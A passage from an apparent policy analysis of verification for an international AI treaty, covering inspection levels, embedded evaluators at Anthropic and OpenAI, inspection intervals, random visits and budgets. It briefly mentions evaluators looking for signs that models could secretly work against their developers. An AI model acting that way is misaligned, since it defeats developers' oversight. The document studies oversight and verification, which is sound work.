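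Any government that signed MIRI's halt today would have to rely heavily on levels 6 and 7, because the instruments at level 5 aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart make a similar but more hopeful point, that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This requires many more inspectors in many more buildings. An agreement about safety tests could start with levels 2 to 4 at most sites and send resident inspectors only to the few frontier developers.

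### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have begun something like level 6 without a treaty. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. His included "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside auditors.

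In effect, model capability triggers these arrangements, since companies accept outsiders because of the models they build, not the number of chips they own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that more powerful models need more demanding risk assessments, and that the company can't publish all the evidence without helping malicious actors or competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, says Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks to spot dangerous risks early. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, and the most important difference is that bank examiners have legal powers, which the evaluators lack.

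Anthropic acted first, and by 15 October it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is in the highest of three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier have a narrow task and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR published reviews of the parts on misalignment and automated research in October and November.

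OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, each with a narrower task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how they divide the work. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire analyses models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce looks for gaps in the company's alignment tests. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the task closest to a treaty inspector's job. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR may set its own priorities within that run.

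The two main arrangements differ from each other, and both differ from the resident inspectors in MIRI's draft:

| | Inspectors in MIRI's draft | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The American and Chinese governments | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | All training code and data for a declared run | Nearly the same as internal risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for four months |
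| Contact with staff | Interviews, especially about banned research | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Substantive talks only with approved staff, unless OpenAI is informed first |
| Reporting | To the technical body, which informs both governments | Public, with narrow redactions that METR can openly dispute | Public, with redactions of confidential information |
| Power to stop training | Yes | None announced | None announced |

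Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that they have less access than an employee, and the published terms support his judgement.

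Independence is a problem at both companies because each selects its own evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds this evaluation directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it examines. METR has no such partnership on record, and Clubic reports that METR's embedded team doesn't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

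These experiments are useful to treaty drafters because they show which terms a company will accept voluntarily. Anthropic gave up its veto over findings but withheld its model architecture, on the grounds that the evaluators might also work for competitors. A company would worry much more about a Chinese or American treaty inspector, yet under MIRI's draft that inspector would see all the training code. Embedded evaluators have no duty to count chips or look for undeclared computing, so they could supplement inspections at the lower levels of the ladder but not replace them.

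### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Interviews and whistleblower programmes don't have to depend on a site's level, because an employee can report a violation at a site of any size, including an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues favour narrow programmes in which staff report violations privately to the verifiers, with protection from governments that might try to silence them. Interviewers would look mainly for inconsistencies between accounts. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

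Reports from staff matter most for rules that can be broken with little trace in hardware. MIRI's draft would enforce its ban on some AI research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 10 people would have an 18% chance of being exposed that year, while one with 200 would have a 98% chance. Real employees' decisions are not independent, since a government can choose loyal staff and threaten them all at once. Even so, the difference suggests that whistleblowers offer more protection against a secret 20,000-chip data centre than against a few specialists running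 a stolen model on one server.

Recent events at OpenAI show how easily staff could come to fear such contacts. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and such fear would keep information from an inspectorate whichever account was correct.

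Apollo Research's terms create a further obstacle because it can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A treaty inspectorate that accepted the same condition would need a government's consent to use uncorroborated testimony against that government. Reuters reports that METR has asked AI companies to allow private staff interviews. A treaty would need at least private interviews and a rule that makes punishing a witness a violation in itself.

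## How often must inspectors return, and when does a site change level?

An agreement meant to stop forbidden models from existing needs inspections frequent enough to catch a training run in progress, because once the run ends, the developer has the model and can copy it. The required frequency depends on breakout time, which is how quickly a violator could finish once it decided to cheat. Scher and colleagues use the term for the whole effort to create a superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that would take. It is much easier to work out how long one cluster would take to exceed one training limit.

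Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. Their safeguards aim for the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material (Larrimore 2012, *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*). The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guideline that detection time should roughly match the time a country needs to turn diverted material into bomb components. The guideline assumes that the country has already built secret workshops and tested the process. An AI inspectorate should likewise assume that a violator has its code, data and staff ready and only has to do the computing.

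### The interval rule

Suppose a violator starts a run just after inspectors leave. Nobody notices until the next visit. Inspectors then need time to establish what they have found, and governments need time to act. All of this has to fit within the breakout time:

interval between checks + time to analyse findings + time to respond < breakout time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives a similar condition for whole countries. If one country secretly resumes development during a pause, the other must find out and restart its own programme before its rival overtakes it.

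A cluster of 1,000 H100s reaches MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 11.7 days, according to the time-to-threshold formula. If analysis takes two days and the response three, inspectors must check at least every 6.7 days. MIRI's draft has countries update their registers every 90 days. The cluster could complete seven forbidden runs between updates, and an accurate update would still list the same 1,000 chips.

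A frontier-scale site is far faster. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. If the whole site worked on one job, it would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 minutes and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 26 hours, on MIRI's assumptions about chip speed. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known in 2025, would take 5.3 days, or 13 days if the chips achieved only 20% of peak speed. Developers normally spread such work over months and use part of the site for other things, but the rule has to cover a government that uses the whole site to finish a run quickly.

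If analysis and response again take five days, each schedule of checks works only up to a certain cluster size:

| Time between checks | Largest cluster under a 10²⁴ FLOP limit | Largest cluster under a 10²⁶ FLOP limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 120 H100s | 12,000 H100s |
| 30 days | 330 | 33,000 |
| 7 days | 970 | 97,000 |
| 1 day | 1,900 | 190,000 |
| None (continuous monitoring) | 2,300 | 230,000 |

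Under MIRI's limit, periodic visits are enough only for sites of up to about 2,000 chips, and larger sites need continuous monitoring. A 20,000-chip data centre has a breakout time of 14 hours whether it is in Switzerland or China, so requiring continuous monitoring doesn't imply suspicion of the host country. An agreement with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could rely on quarterly visits for sites of up to 12,000 chips and reserve continuous monitoring for the very largest.

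For clusters larger than those in the last row, even instant detection leaves too little time unless governments can act in less than five days. Either someone must be able to stop a run within hours or minutes, or no large run may start without approval. MIRI's draft allows for devices that could switch off chips remotely, but the United States and China could each veto the shutdown of its own site. Challenge inspections would also be too slow. A country has 24 hours to admit inspectors after the council calls for a visit, and a cluster of 12,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

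The draft requires continuous verification at every registered cluster, including those with fewer than 120 chips. Small clusters need this because the draft separately bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and sixteen H100s could exceed that limit in 73 days, less than one register cycle. The workload may be manageable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that as the dangerous cluster size falls, control of known chips remains feasible because inspectors monitor each chip individually, but the search for hidden capacity becomes intractable.

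Inspectors can repeat different checks at different intervals. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017), the IAEA's inspection goal has one part for quantity, which usually covers a year's material, and another for timeliness, which relies on periodic inspections to rule out an abrupt diversion. In practice the agency puts more weight on quantity. An AI inspectorate could similarly count every chip once a year and do quicker checks of chip use in between, but it would have to give timeliness more weight because an operator can break the rules with a large cluster in hours.

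### Random visits and a shrinking window

Visits at unpredictable times could deter a violator even if they don't meet the interval rule. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts the race. Once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, cheating is no better than cooperating, because its expected payoff falls to about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2). Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides two of the values behind them.

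The same odds can be applied to the 1,000-chip cluster, where inspectors have to arrive within the first 6.7 days of a run. If every visit exposed a run in progress, random visits averaging one every 17 or 18 days would give a 32% chance of detection. A 95% chance would require a visit about every two days on average. A 32% chance might be enough for an agreement about safety tests, but it is a poor basis for MIRI's halt, because 68% of attempts would succeed and a single success could defeat the halt.

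*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets a more lenient deadline, requiring inspectors to catch a forbidden run within a set number of days after it ends. Its guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because inspectors are very unlikely to find a copy of a model that a chip saved just after the run passed the limit. Late detection still lets governments punish a violator. Under a milder agreement, they could also require the missing safety tests before the developer releases the model.

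Inspection intervals may have to shorten over time. Gan models a follower that is six months behind a leader that has stopped. Catching up would take the follower 12 months, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If compute doubles every six months during the pause, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A rival that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore find out in time if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but if it began a year later, the follower would already have overtaken the rival.

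More monitoring can make up for the shorter window until the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These times depend on assumed numbers, but the trend is convincing as long as chip stocks keep growing. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council limit annual chip production, partly to prevent a rapid breakout.

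### How quickly large sites grow

The number of chips at a site can change greatly between two registers. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company built the original Colossus in 122 days, then doubled it to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Epoch AI's dates for 100,000 and 200,000 H100-equivalents are 168 days apart, so xAI may have counted the 92 days only from the start of work on the expansion.

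Colossus 2 appears to have grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that it had no working capacity on 8 September 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents on 19 October and 560,000 the following April. If its owner had filed a quarterly register on 8 September, the next would have been due seven weeks after the site, one of the world's largest for AI, began operating.

Construction gives much earlier warning. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. When Epoch AI dates a site from satellite images, it normally assumes that the site starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior and install servers. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting. They can't show the chips, though, and Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity could be wrong by a factor of two.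 Inspectors would know that a large site was coming, but might not know whether it would exceed a threshold.

Company announcements aren't enough to establish when a site has changed level. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines Colossus and a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and finds inconsistencies between the announcements and the activity visible from space.

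### Moving up a level

A treaty could classify each site by its installed capacity or the capacity due within six months, whichever is larger. Inspectors would estimate the capacity due from chip orders, power connections and building permits, and check it against satellite images. Six months is realistic because Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time for buying $30 million to $1 billion worth of chips at about half a year. An operator that declared an expansion when it ordered the chips would give inspectors months to install meters and cameras, and the chips could stay off until the instruments worked. The 14 days' notice in MIRI's draft is enough for inspectors to watch a delivery, but probably not to install the instruments.

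Connecting two sites can shorten breakout time without adding any chips. Two separate clusters of 600 H100s would each need 19.5 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while all 1,200 chips linked together would need less than ten days if the link was fast enough. Operators should give notice before they connect sites, and inspectors should treat the pair as one cluster from the day they are connected. A merger between two companies doesn't by itself change how their chips connect, so it should prompt a check for new links but shouldn't automatically raise the sites' inspection level.

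Switched-off chips should still count towards a site's level, because the operator may be able to restart them within hours. Inspections of these chips can be simpler, with a sealed meter replacing the review of job logs. The site's level should fall only if the chips would take a long time to bring back, for instance because the operator has moved them to a distant, monitored warehouse.

The hardest change to plan for comes when a model unexpectedly passes a capability threshold. Every site that holds a copy would have to move to a higher inspection level at once, and the developer would have to stop making copies until inspectors had repeated the test. Similar models in training elsewhere might have the same ability, so the power in MIRI's draft to pause a whole class of training runs would be useful. Cloud companies would also need rules, because Epoch AI estimates that renting chips takes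 almost no time, and a customer could therefore bring such a model to a lightly inspected site overnight. The site's operator would have to ask customers about a model's test results before running it.

### Why moving down should take longer

Keeping a 1,000-chip cluster on weekly checks for six months longer than necessary adds about 26 visits, less any that inspectors would have made anyway. If inspectors move it to quarterly checks too soon, its operator could complete seven forbidden runs before they return. A site should therefore move up a level as soon as it crosses a threshold, but move down only after two consecutive registers (about six months) show lower capacity and inspectors have confirmed where the missing chips went.

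Colossus 1 shows how a quicker rule could change a site's level too readily. Epoch AI's estimate for the site fell from 280,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025 to 210,000 in September, then returned to 280,000 by 7 November. Under such a rule, a threshold at 250,000 would have moved the site down a level and back up within two months, whether chips left the building or the estimate was wrong. Setting the downward threshold lower than the upward one, perhaps at 80% of it, would also prevent repeated changes at sites close to the threshold.

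Scher and colleagues suggest that large data centres might need closer monitoring if they once trained frontier models. Some very small sites could leave monitoring altogether because they have too few chips, or the wrong type, for a large training run. Inspectors should be able to resume monitoring those sites if distributed training improves, a risk that Scher and Thiergart raise.

### Disputes and investment

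Most disputes over classification should be about facts, and each kind of fact needs its own procedure. If the parties disagree about the number of chips, inspectors and the operator can count them together. If they disagree about whether two buildings form one cluster, engineers can measure the link between them. A disputed capability test is harder to resolve, but two independent laboratories could repeat it under conditions both sides accepted in advance. A standing technical panel could settle the remaining cases within, say, 30 days.

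The higher level should apply while the dispute lasts, or a violator could finish its training run during the appeal. This is easier to accept if a higher level is not an accusation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies similarly notes that in nuclear inspections, a failure to meet the inspection goal is not in itself evidence of diversion.

MIRI's draft could leave disputes over a site's level unresolved, because the United States and China could also veto closer inspection of their own sites. Drafters could reduce this problem by writing the formula for each level into the treaty. A site would then move up automatically, and the veto would apply only to moving it down.

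Investors could object that frequent reclassification would make data centres too risky to finance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Owners of very large sites must also commit two or three years ahead. Designers of network taps hope to keep costs within 1% to 10% of the cost of the hardware. If monitoring equipment cost that much, a change of level could add $300 million to $3 billion per gigawatt.

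The objection is weakest for the sites where the most money is at stake. A gigawatt site would hold around a million H100-equivalents, so it would need continuous monitoring under either limit in the table above. Its owner could budget for the highest inspection level from the start, and further growth would not change that level. A halt would worry the owner far more than a change of level, because it would ban the most valuable use of the hardware.

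Owners of medium-sized sites have a better case, especially cloud companies whose level could rise because of a customer's model. Drafters could give them a year to install new equipment after a change in the rules. Because a breakout takes only days, inspectors would have to do the extra checks in person in the meantime.

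## Should a formula or a judgement about each state direct inspectors?

Suppose two countries each declare 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the first, its register matches the chipmakers' sales records. In the second, a closed aluminium smelter is drawing power again, several engineers who trained large models abroad have come home, and customs records suggest that another 30,000 chips arrived. A formula based on declared capacity would send the same number of inspectors to both. Under *state-level judgement*, inspectors would assess each country as a whole and spend more time in the second.

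### The case for a formula

With a formula, a government or a company planning a data centre can work out in advance how many visits to expect, and a parliament can check the figure before the government signs. A visit implies no accusation because it follows from a chip count. If a powerful member asks the inspectorate to go easier on an ally or harder on a rival, staff can point to the treaty. An AI inspectorate would badly need this protection, because the two countries with most of the chips also have large intelligence services and good reasons to pass on damaging stories about each other.

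The IAEA has long used something close to a formula. Its Safeguards Criteria have specified since the late 1980s how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Inspectors aim to detect a sudden loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of spent fuel within three months, and of natural or low-enriched uranium within a year. The target chance of detection is 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

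In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2014), the Russian ambassador Grigory Berdennikov defended this system. He argued that it left little room for politics because the amount and type of nuclear material and the number and type of facilities determined the inspectors' work in advance. Countries with the same legal obligations faced the same requirements, whatever their alliances.

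### How the IAEA assesses a whole country

The main weakness of such criteria is that they apply to what a country has declared. The IAEA also says that its criteria listed activities but not their objectives, so staff concentrated on completing the list. Under its alternative, the *state-level concept*, the agency considers all of a country's nuclear activities and capabilities together. By 2014 it had tailored plans for 53 countries. All of them had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and the agency had concluded that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* calls this programme the first large-scale use of safeguards designed for states rather than facilities.

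For a country that has placed all its nuclear material under safeguards, staff prepare a plan in four steps:

1. They list every technically plausible route to material for a weapon. In the agency's example, a country with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a hidden workshop, irradiate them in the reactor and separate the resulting plutonium at another hidden site.
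2. They set an objective for detecting each step, such as misuse of the reactor.
3. They rank the objectives. Those that cover several routes, or material close to weapons use, get higher priority, and staff also consider what the country is technically able to do.
4. They choose inspection measures for each objective and schedule them in a yearly plan. Where possible they identify more than one measure, so that they can compare costs.

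This analysis makes no judgement about whether the country wants a weapon. Staff also take account of six factors, each of which has a rough equivalent for AI:

| IAEA factor | Examples | What an AI inspectorate could assess |
|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement and past conclusions | Whether all nuclear material remains in peaceful use | Whether inspectors have already verified the absence of undeclared clusters |
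| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Facilities, research, imports | Chips, chip factories, power connections, teams that can train large models |
| National accounting system | National inspections and audits | Government audits of the chip register |
| Measures that inspectors can use there | Remote monitoring, unannounced visits | Sealed power meters, unannounced visits |
| Cooperation | Timely reports, visas, access | Timely registers, visas, access |
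| Experience in the country | Unresolved discrepancies, power cuts that affect equipment | Unexplained gaps between chip sales and chip counts |

For the second country above, an AI inspectorate might identify three routes to a forbidden training run: unreported time on the declared chips, smuggled chips in the smelter, and rented chips abroad. To use the smelter, someone would have to buy the chips through a front company, get them past customs, connect the power and hire staff. Inspectors would look for the steps hardest to hide. All three routes require people who can run a large training job, so inspectors would give staff interviews high priority.

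Some of this evidence is available without the country's help. Harack and colleagues expect governments to be able to see the broad shape of each other's investments in compute and power, but not exactly what the chips are doing. An AI analysis would also be less complete than a nuclear one, because the routes to plutonium are well known, while a new training method could open a route that no analyst had listed.

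### The agency's assurances and Russia's objections

Disagreement over the state-level concept began in 2012, according to *Lexical History of the State-level Concept* (2021) from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre. The IAEA tried to explain the concept in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), but the safeguards lawyer Laura Rockwood describes the response as "decidedly vitriolic". Some of the disagreement came from confusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that governments didn't know whether several names for the reform meant the same thing, or which countries it would cover. The IAEA also had to clarify whether its investigation of Iran was a trial of methods it would later use routinely elsewhere.

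The IAEA responded to governments' questions about the 2013 report with a second one in August 2014. It assured them that the concept would create no new rights or obligations, and that the six factors were a complete list and excluded politics. Inspections would not move from one group of countries to another. Staff would validate outside information and take up any questions with the country first, and a committee would review each country's evaluation. In September the agency's members added that each country must agree to the practical arrangements for inspections on its territory.

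When Berdennikov spoke that October, he welcomed these commitments but thought the framework was still incomplete. He had three main objections:

- **Outside intelligence.** Governments could supply false allegations to put pressure on a rival, or use the agency to check what their own spies had told them. He wanted the agency to disclose the origin of any information it had not gathered through its own inspections, and to defend it in open discussion before the Board of Governors.
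- **Objectivity.** In his view, judgements about a country's cooperation and the agency's experience there depended on staff opinion. The phrase "related technical capabilities" was so vague that it could cover almost anything.
- **Endless suspicion.** A country without an additional protocol might face more and more inspections while the agency followed up hints of undeclared activity. He wanted staff to ask the country for an explanation first, and then leave the next step to the board.

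Berdennikov was partly right about objectivity. Inspectors can count late reports and refused visas, but they can't reduce all of a country's cooperation to a number. His demand for open disclosure goes too far, because a government that had to expose a source would often share nothing. The agency's experience supports careful use of third-party information. It found some of this information accurate and some not credible, and in several cases its evaluation of all the available evidence led it to find nuclear material or activities that a country should have declared.

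The agency kept the concept despite the dispute. A paper published by NTI, a nuclear-security nonprofit, reports that the agency finished updating its 53 plans in 2016, although VCDNP found that the argument was still going on in 2021. An AI treaty would probably face a harder dispute, because the United States and China would be the main subjects of state-level judgement. Russia's own obligations under nuclear safeguards were limited, since the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only at selected facilities. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power. Inspectors who kept files on a country's engineers would add to that danger.

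### Why visits must be partly random

Whichever system governments choose, a violator must not be able to predict which sites inspectors will visit. Mathematicians study this problem with *inspection games*, which *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines as models of an inspector checking a party that may gain by breaking a rule. Suppose inspectors can visit only one of two sites. If they always visit the larger, a violator can use the smaller and never be caught. If they choose by coin toss, they have a 50% chance of detecting a violation at either site.

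Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > chance of escape × gain from cheating

If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating, a detection chance just above 10% is enough to deter cheating. If the loss and the gain are equal, the chance must exceed 50%. Perhaps no realistic penalty would deter a government that expected a decisive advantage from superintelligence.

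A treaty could publish each site's chance of a visit and keep the draw secret. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of the book *Compliance Quantified*, analyses games in which the inspector credibly announces a strategy in advance, and Avenhaus and Zamir (1995) find in *Inspection Games* that this idea applies naturally to inspections. The inspectorate could release a hash of its list of chosen sites in January and the list itself in December, which would show that nobody had swapped sites under pressure.

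The value of random visits depends on how many sites a violation involves. If inspectors choose *n* different sites at random from *N*, and *m* of the sites are violating the rules:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 400 small sites, 20 visits and inspectors who recognise every violation they see, the results are:

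| Sites involved in the violation | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 50 | 93.5% |

Inspectors choosing sites at random would have to visit 380 of the 400 to have a 95% chance of finding a single violating site. If 50 sites are involved, 22 visits are enough. If each site has 1,000 H100s, then on MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, one site can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, which is enough to violate the draft's training ban. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one site more than three years, but 50 sites could finish it in 23 days if distributed training was efficient. Random visits are therefore much better at detecting violations of a high training limit than of a low one.

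These odds depend on what inspectors can learn from a visit and on when they visit. If each visit to a violating site has only a 50% chance of exposing the violation, the chance of detection falls from 5% to 2.5% with one such site, and from 93.5% to about 73% with 50. If 20 visits are spread over a year, on average little more than one falls within a 23-day run, so the chance of catching the run in progress is only about 15%.

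Records that operators can't change would let inspectors check earlier activity. The IAEA uses "mailbox" declarations, in which operators submit time-stamped data that they can't take back, and inspectors check it at random. With hashed job logs, inspectors visiting an AI site in December could check what its chips did in March. Such a check might come too late to stop a forbidden model from being copied, but it would deter governments that feared exposure.

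Random selection also bears on whether to spread inspection effort or concentrate it. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, find that the answer depends on how detection improves with effort. Imagine two sites and enough staff for one full inspection:

- If half an inspection gives a 71% chance of detection, inspectors should split their time. Each site then faces a 71% chance, compared with 50% if they inspect one site fully and choose it by coin toss.
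- If half an inspection gives only a 25% chance, the coin toss is better, because each site still faces a 50% chance.

Chip counts probably resemble the first case, since checking the first few dozen servers reveals most large removals. Full compute accounting may resemble the second, because power readings, job logs and re-runs are much stronger evidence together than separately. Inspectors could then spread chip counts across many sites and do full audits at a few sites chosen at random.

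Avenhaus and Kilgour conclude that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can be very inefficient. That is a reason to avoid a rigid formula, but inspectors can do so without judging a government's character. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) similarly uses game theory to divide resources among countries, because the nuclear treaty as originally conceived stressed objectivity.

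### One budget, divided three ways

The OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024 took about 2,180 inspector-days. Suppose an AI inspectorate has the same number of inspector-days to cover 500 declared sites, and that a visit takes 21 inspector-days at the largest sites, 18 at medium ones and eight at small ones, in line with the OPCW's averages for different classes of plant. The inspectorate could divide its time in proportion to computing capacity, visit every site equally often, or weight its time by risk. A risk-weighted plan might give 40% of the time to the largest sites, 25% to medium ones, 15% to small ones and 20% to places where evidence suggests a problem, including countries with no declared sites.

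| | By capacity | Equal per site | By risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to 20 sites of 400,000 H100s | 83 | 9 | 42 |
| Visits to 80 sites of 20,000 | 19 | 34 | 30 |
| Visits to 400 sites of 1,000 | 11 | 172 | 41 |
| Visits prompted by evidence | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Chance of visiting one particular small site | 3% | 43% | 10% |
| Chance of visiting at least one of 50 violating small sites | 77% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

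Equal treatment covers small sites best, but the largest sites, which together hold 80% of the chips, would each wait more than two years for a visit. Allocation by capacity would send inspectors to each of those sites about four times a year but leave a typical small site waiting 37 years. Neither plan would send inspectors to a country that declares nothing. The risk-weighted plan seems best overall, but someone has to choose the percentages, and a government that influenced the choice could direct inspectors towards its rivals.

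The IAEA doesn't spend in proportion to the amount of nuclear material a country holds either. In 2014, the 53 countries with tailor-made state-level plans had 75% of all nuclear material under safeguards and accounted for about 50% of the safeguards budget. Another 55 countries, which had comprehensive safeguards but no additional protocol, had 2% of the material and accounted for more than 20% of the budget. The agency therefore spent over 15 times as much per unit of material in the second group. It presents the savings in the first group as a benefit of the plans, but the comparison is confounded because countries have different facilities, each country brings some fixed costs, and the second group included Iran.

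An OPCW-sized budget of inspector-days would not cover permanent inspectors. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector at each of the 20 largest sites every day would take 14,600 inspector-days a year, almost seven times the whole budget. If each inspector could spend 100 days a year on site, the visits in the table would need 22 inspectors and the permanent teams would need 146, not counting analysts at headquarters.

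Instruments could replace some of these people. By the end of 2013 the IAEA had 278 remote monitoring systems at 123 facilities. But such equipment needs its own funding. Members contributed more than €20 million in 2012 to programmes supporting the IAEA's safeguards work (IAEA, 2013). An AI inspectorate would probably need more at first, because many of its instruments don't exist yet.

### A formula with a capped reserve

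A hybrid could keep most of the formula's predictability and still let inspectors respond to evidence. The treaty's formula would allocate 80% of inspector-days, with public odds and a secret draw, and no official could reduce a country's share. The other 20% would be a reserve, which under the budget above would cover about 24 visits of 18 inspector-days each. No country could receive more than six of these visits in a year, so a campaign against one government could use at most a quarter of the reserve. The CFE treaty's cap on challenge inspections worked similarly.

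Inspectors could use the reserve only for reasons listed in the treaty, such as:

- Sales or customs records show more chips than the register does.
- A building uses a large amount of power that no known business explains.
- An operator has not explained a discrepancy from an earlier visit.
- A government has filed its register late or refused entry to inspectors.
- Another government has supplied information that inspectors have confirmed from an independent source.

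The movement of skilled staff could support one of these reasons but would not be enough by itself, since engineers often change jobs and countries.

Inspectors would write down the reason for each visit beforehand. Afterwards, a panel with no members from the accusing or inspected country would decide whether the evidence had justified the visit. The panel could see intelligence in confidence, which would address much of Berdennikov's concern without exposing sources. If the panel found the visit unjustified, the limit on visits to the inspected country would fall by one the following year.

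The IAEA's practice of asking the country for an explanation before inspecting would need to change. The operator of a large cluster could break MIRI's training ban and delete the evidence while the government drafted a reply. At declared sites, inspectors should therefore ask for an explanation when they arrive. Undeclared buildings would fall under the treaty's rules for challenge inspections.

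Because the reserve can only add visits, the inspectorate couldn't use it to reward friendly governments. But this limit also gives up the savings the IAEA makes by inspecting trusted countries less. A fixed discount could recover some of them. For example, a country with three years of accurate registers and working remote instruments might receive a quarter fewer routine visits under the formula. Any unused reserve should go to random visits, so that staff don't need to find suspicions to use it. If all of it went to small sites, it would provide about 54 more visits and raise each site's yearly chance of a visit from 10% to 24%.

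Verification always leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand ever more assurance, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. The cap also helps with this problem, because governments would settle in advance how much extra inspection any country must accept on grounds of suspicion.

The right size for the reserve depends on the agreement. If governments only want proof that certain models passed safety tests, most of the work is at known developers, and 10% of the budget might be enough. One hidden cluster could defeat a halt on large training runs, so inspectors enforcing a halt might need half the budget to follow up evidence. A reserve that large would bring back most of Russia's objections, and the review panel would need the power to stop a visit as well as criticise it afterwards.

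## Can small or scattered clusters escape inspection?

A developer could try to hide forbidden work from inspectors in three ways. It could do something dangerous on one small cluster, train a large model across many small clusters, or rent chips from several cloud companies so that none of them sees a large job. Inspectors would need different evidence to detect each method.

### One small cluster working alone

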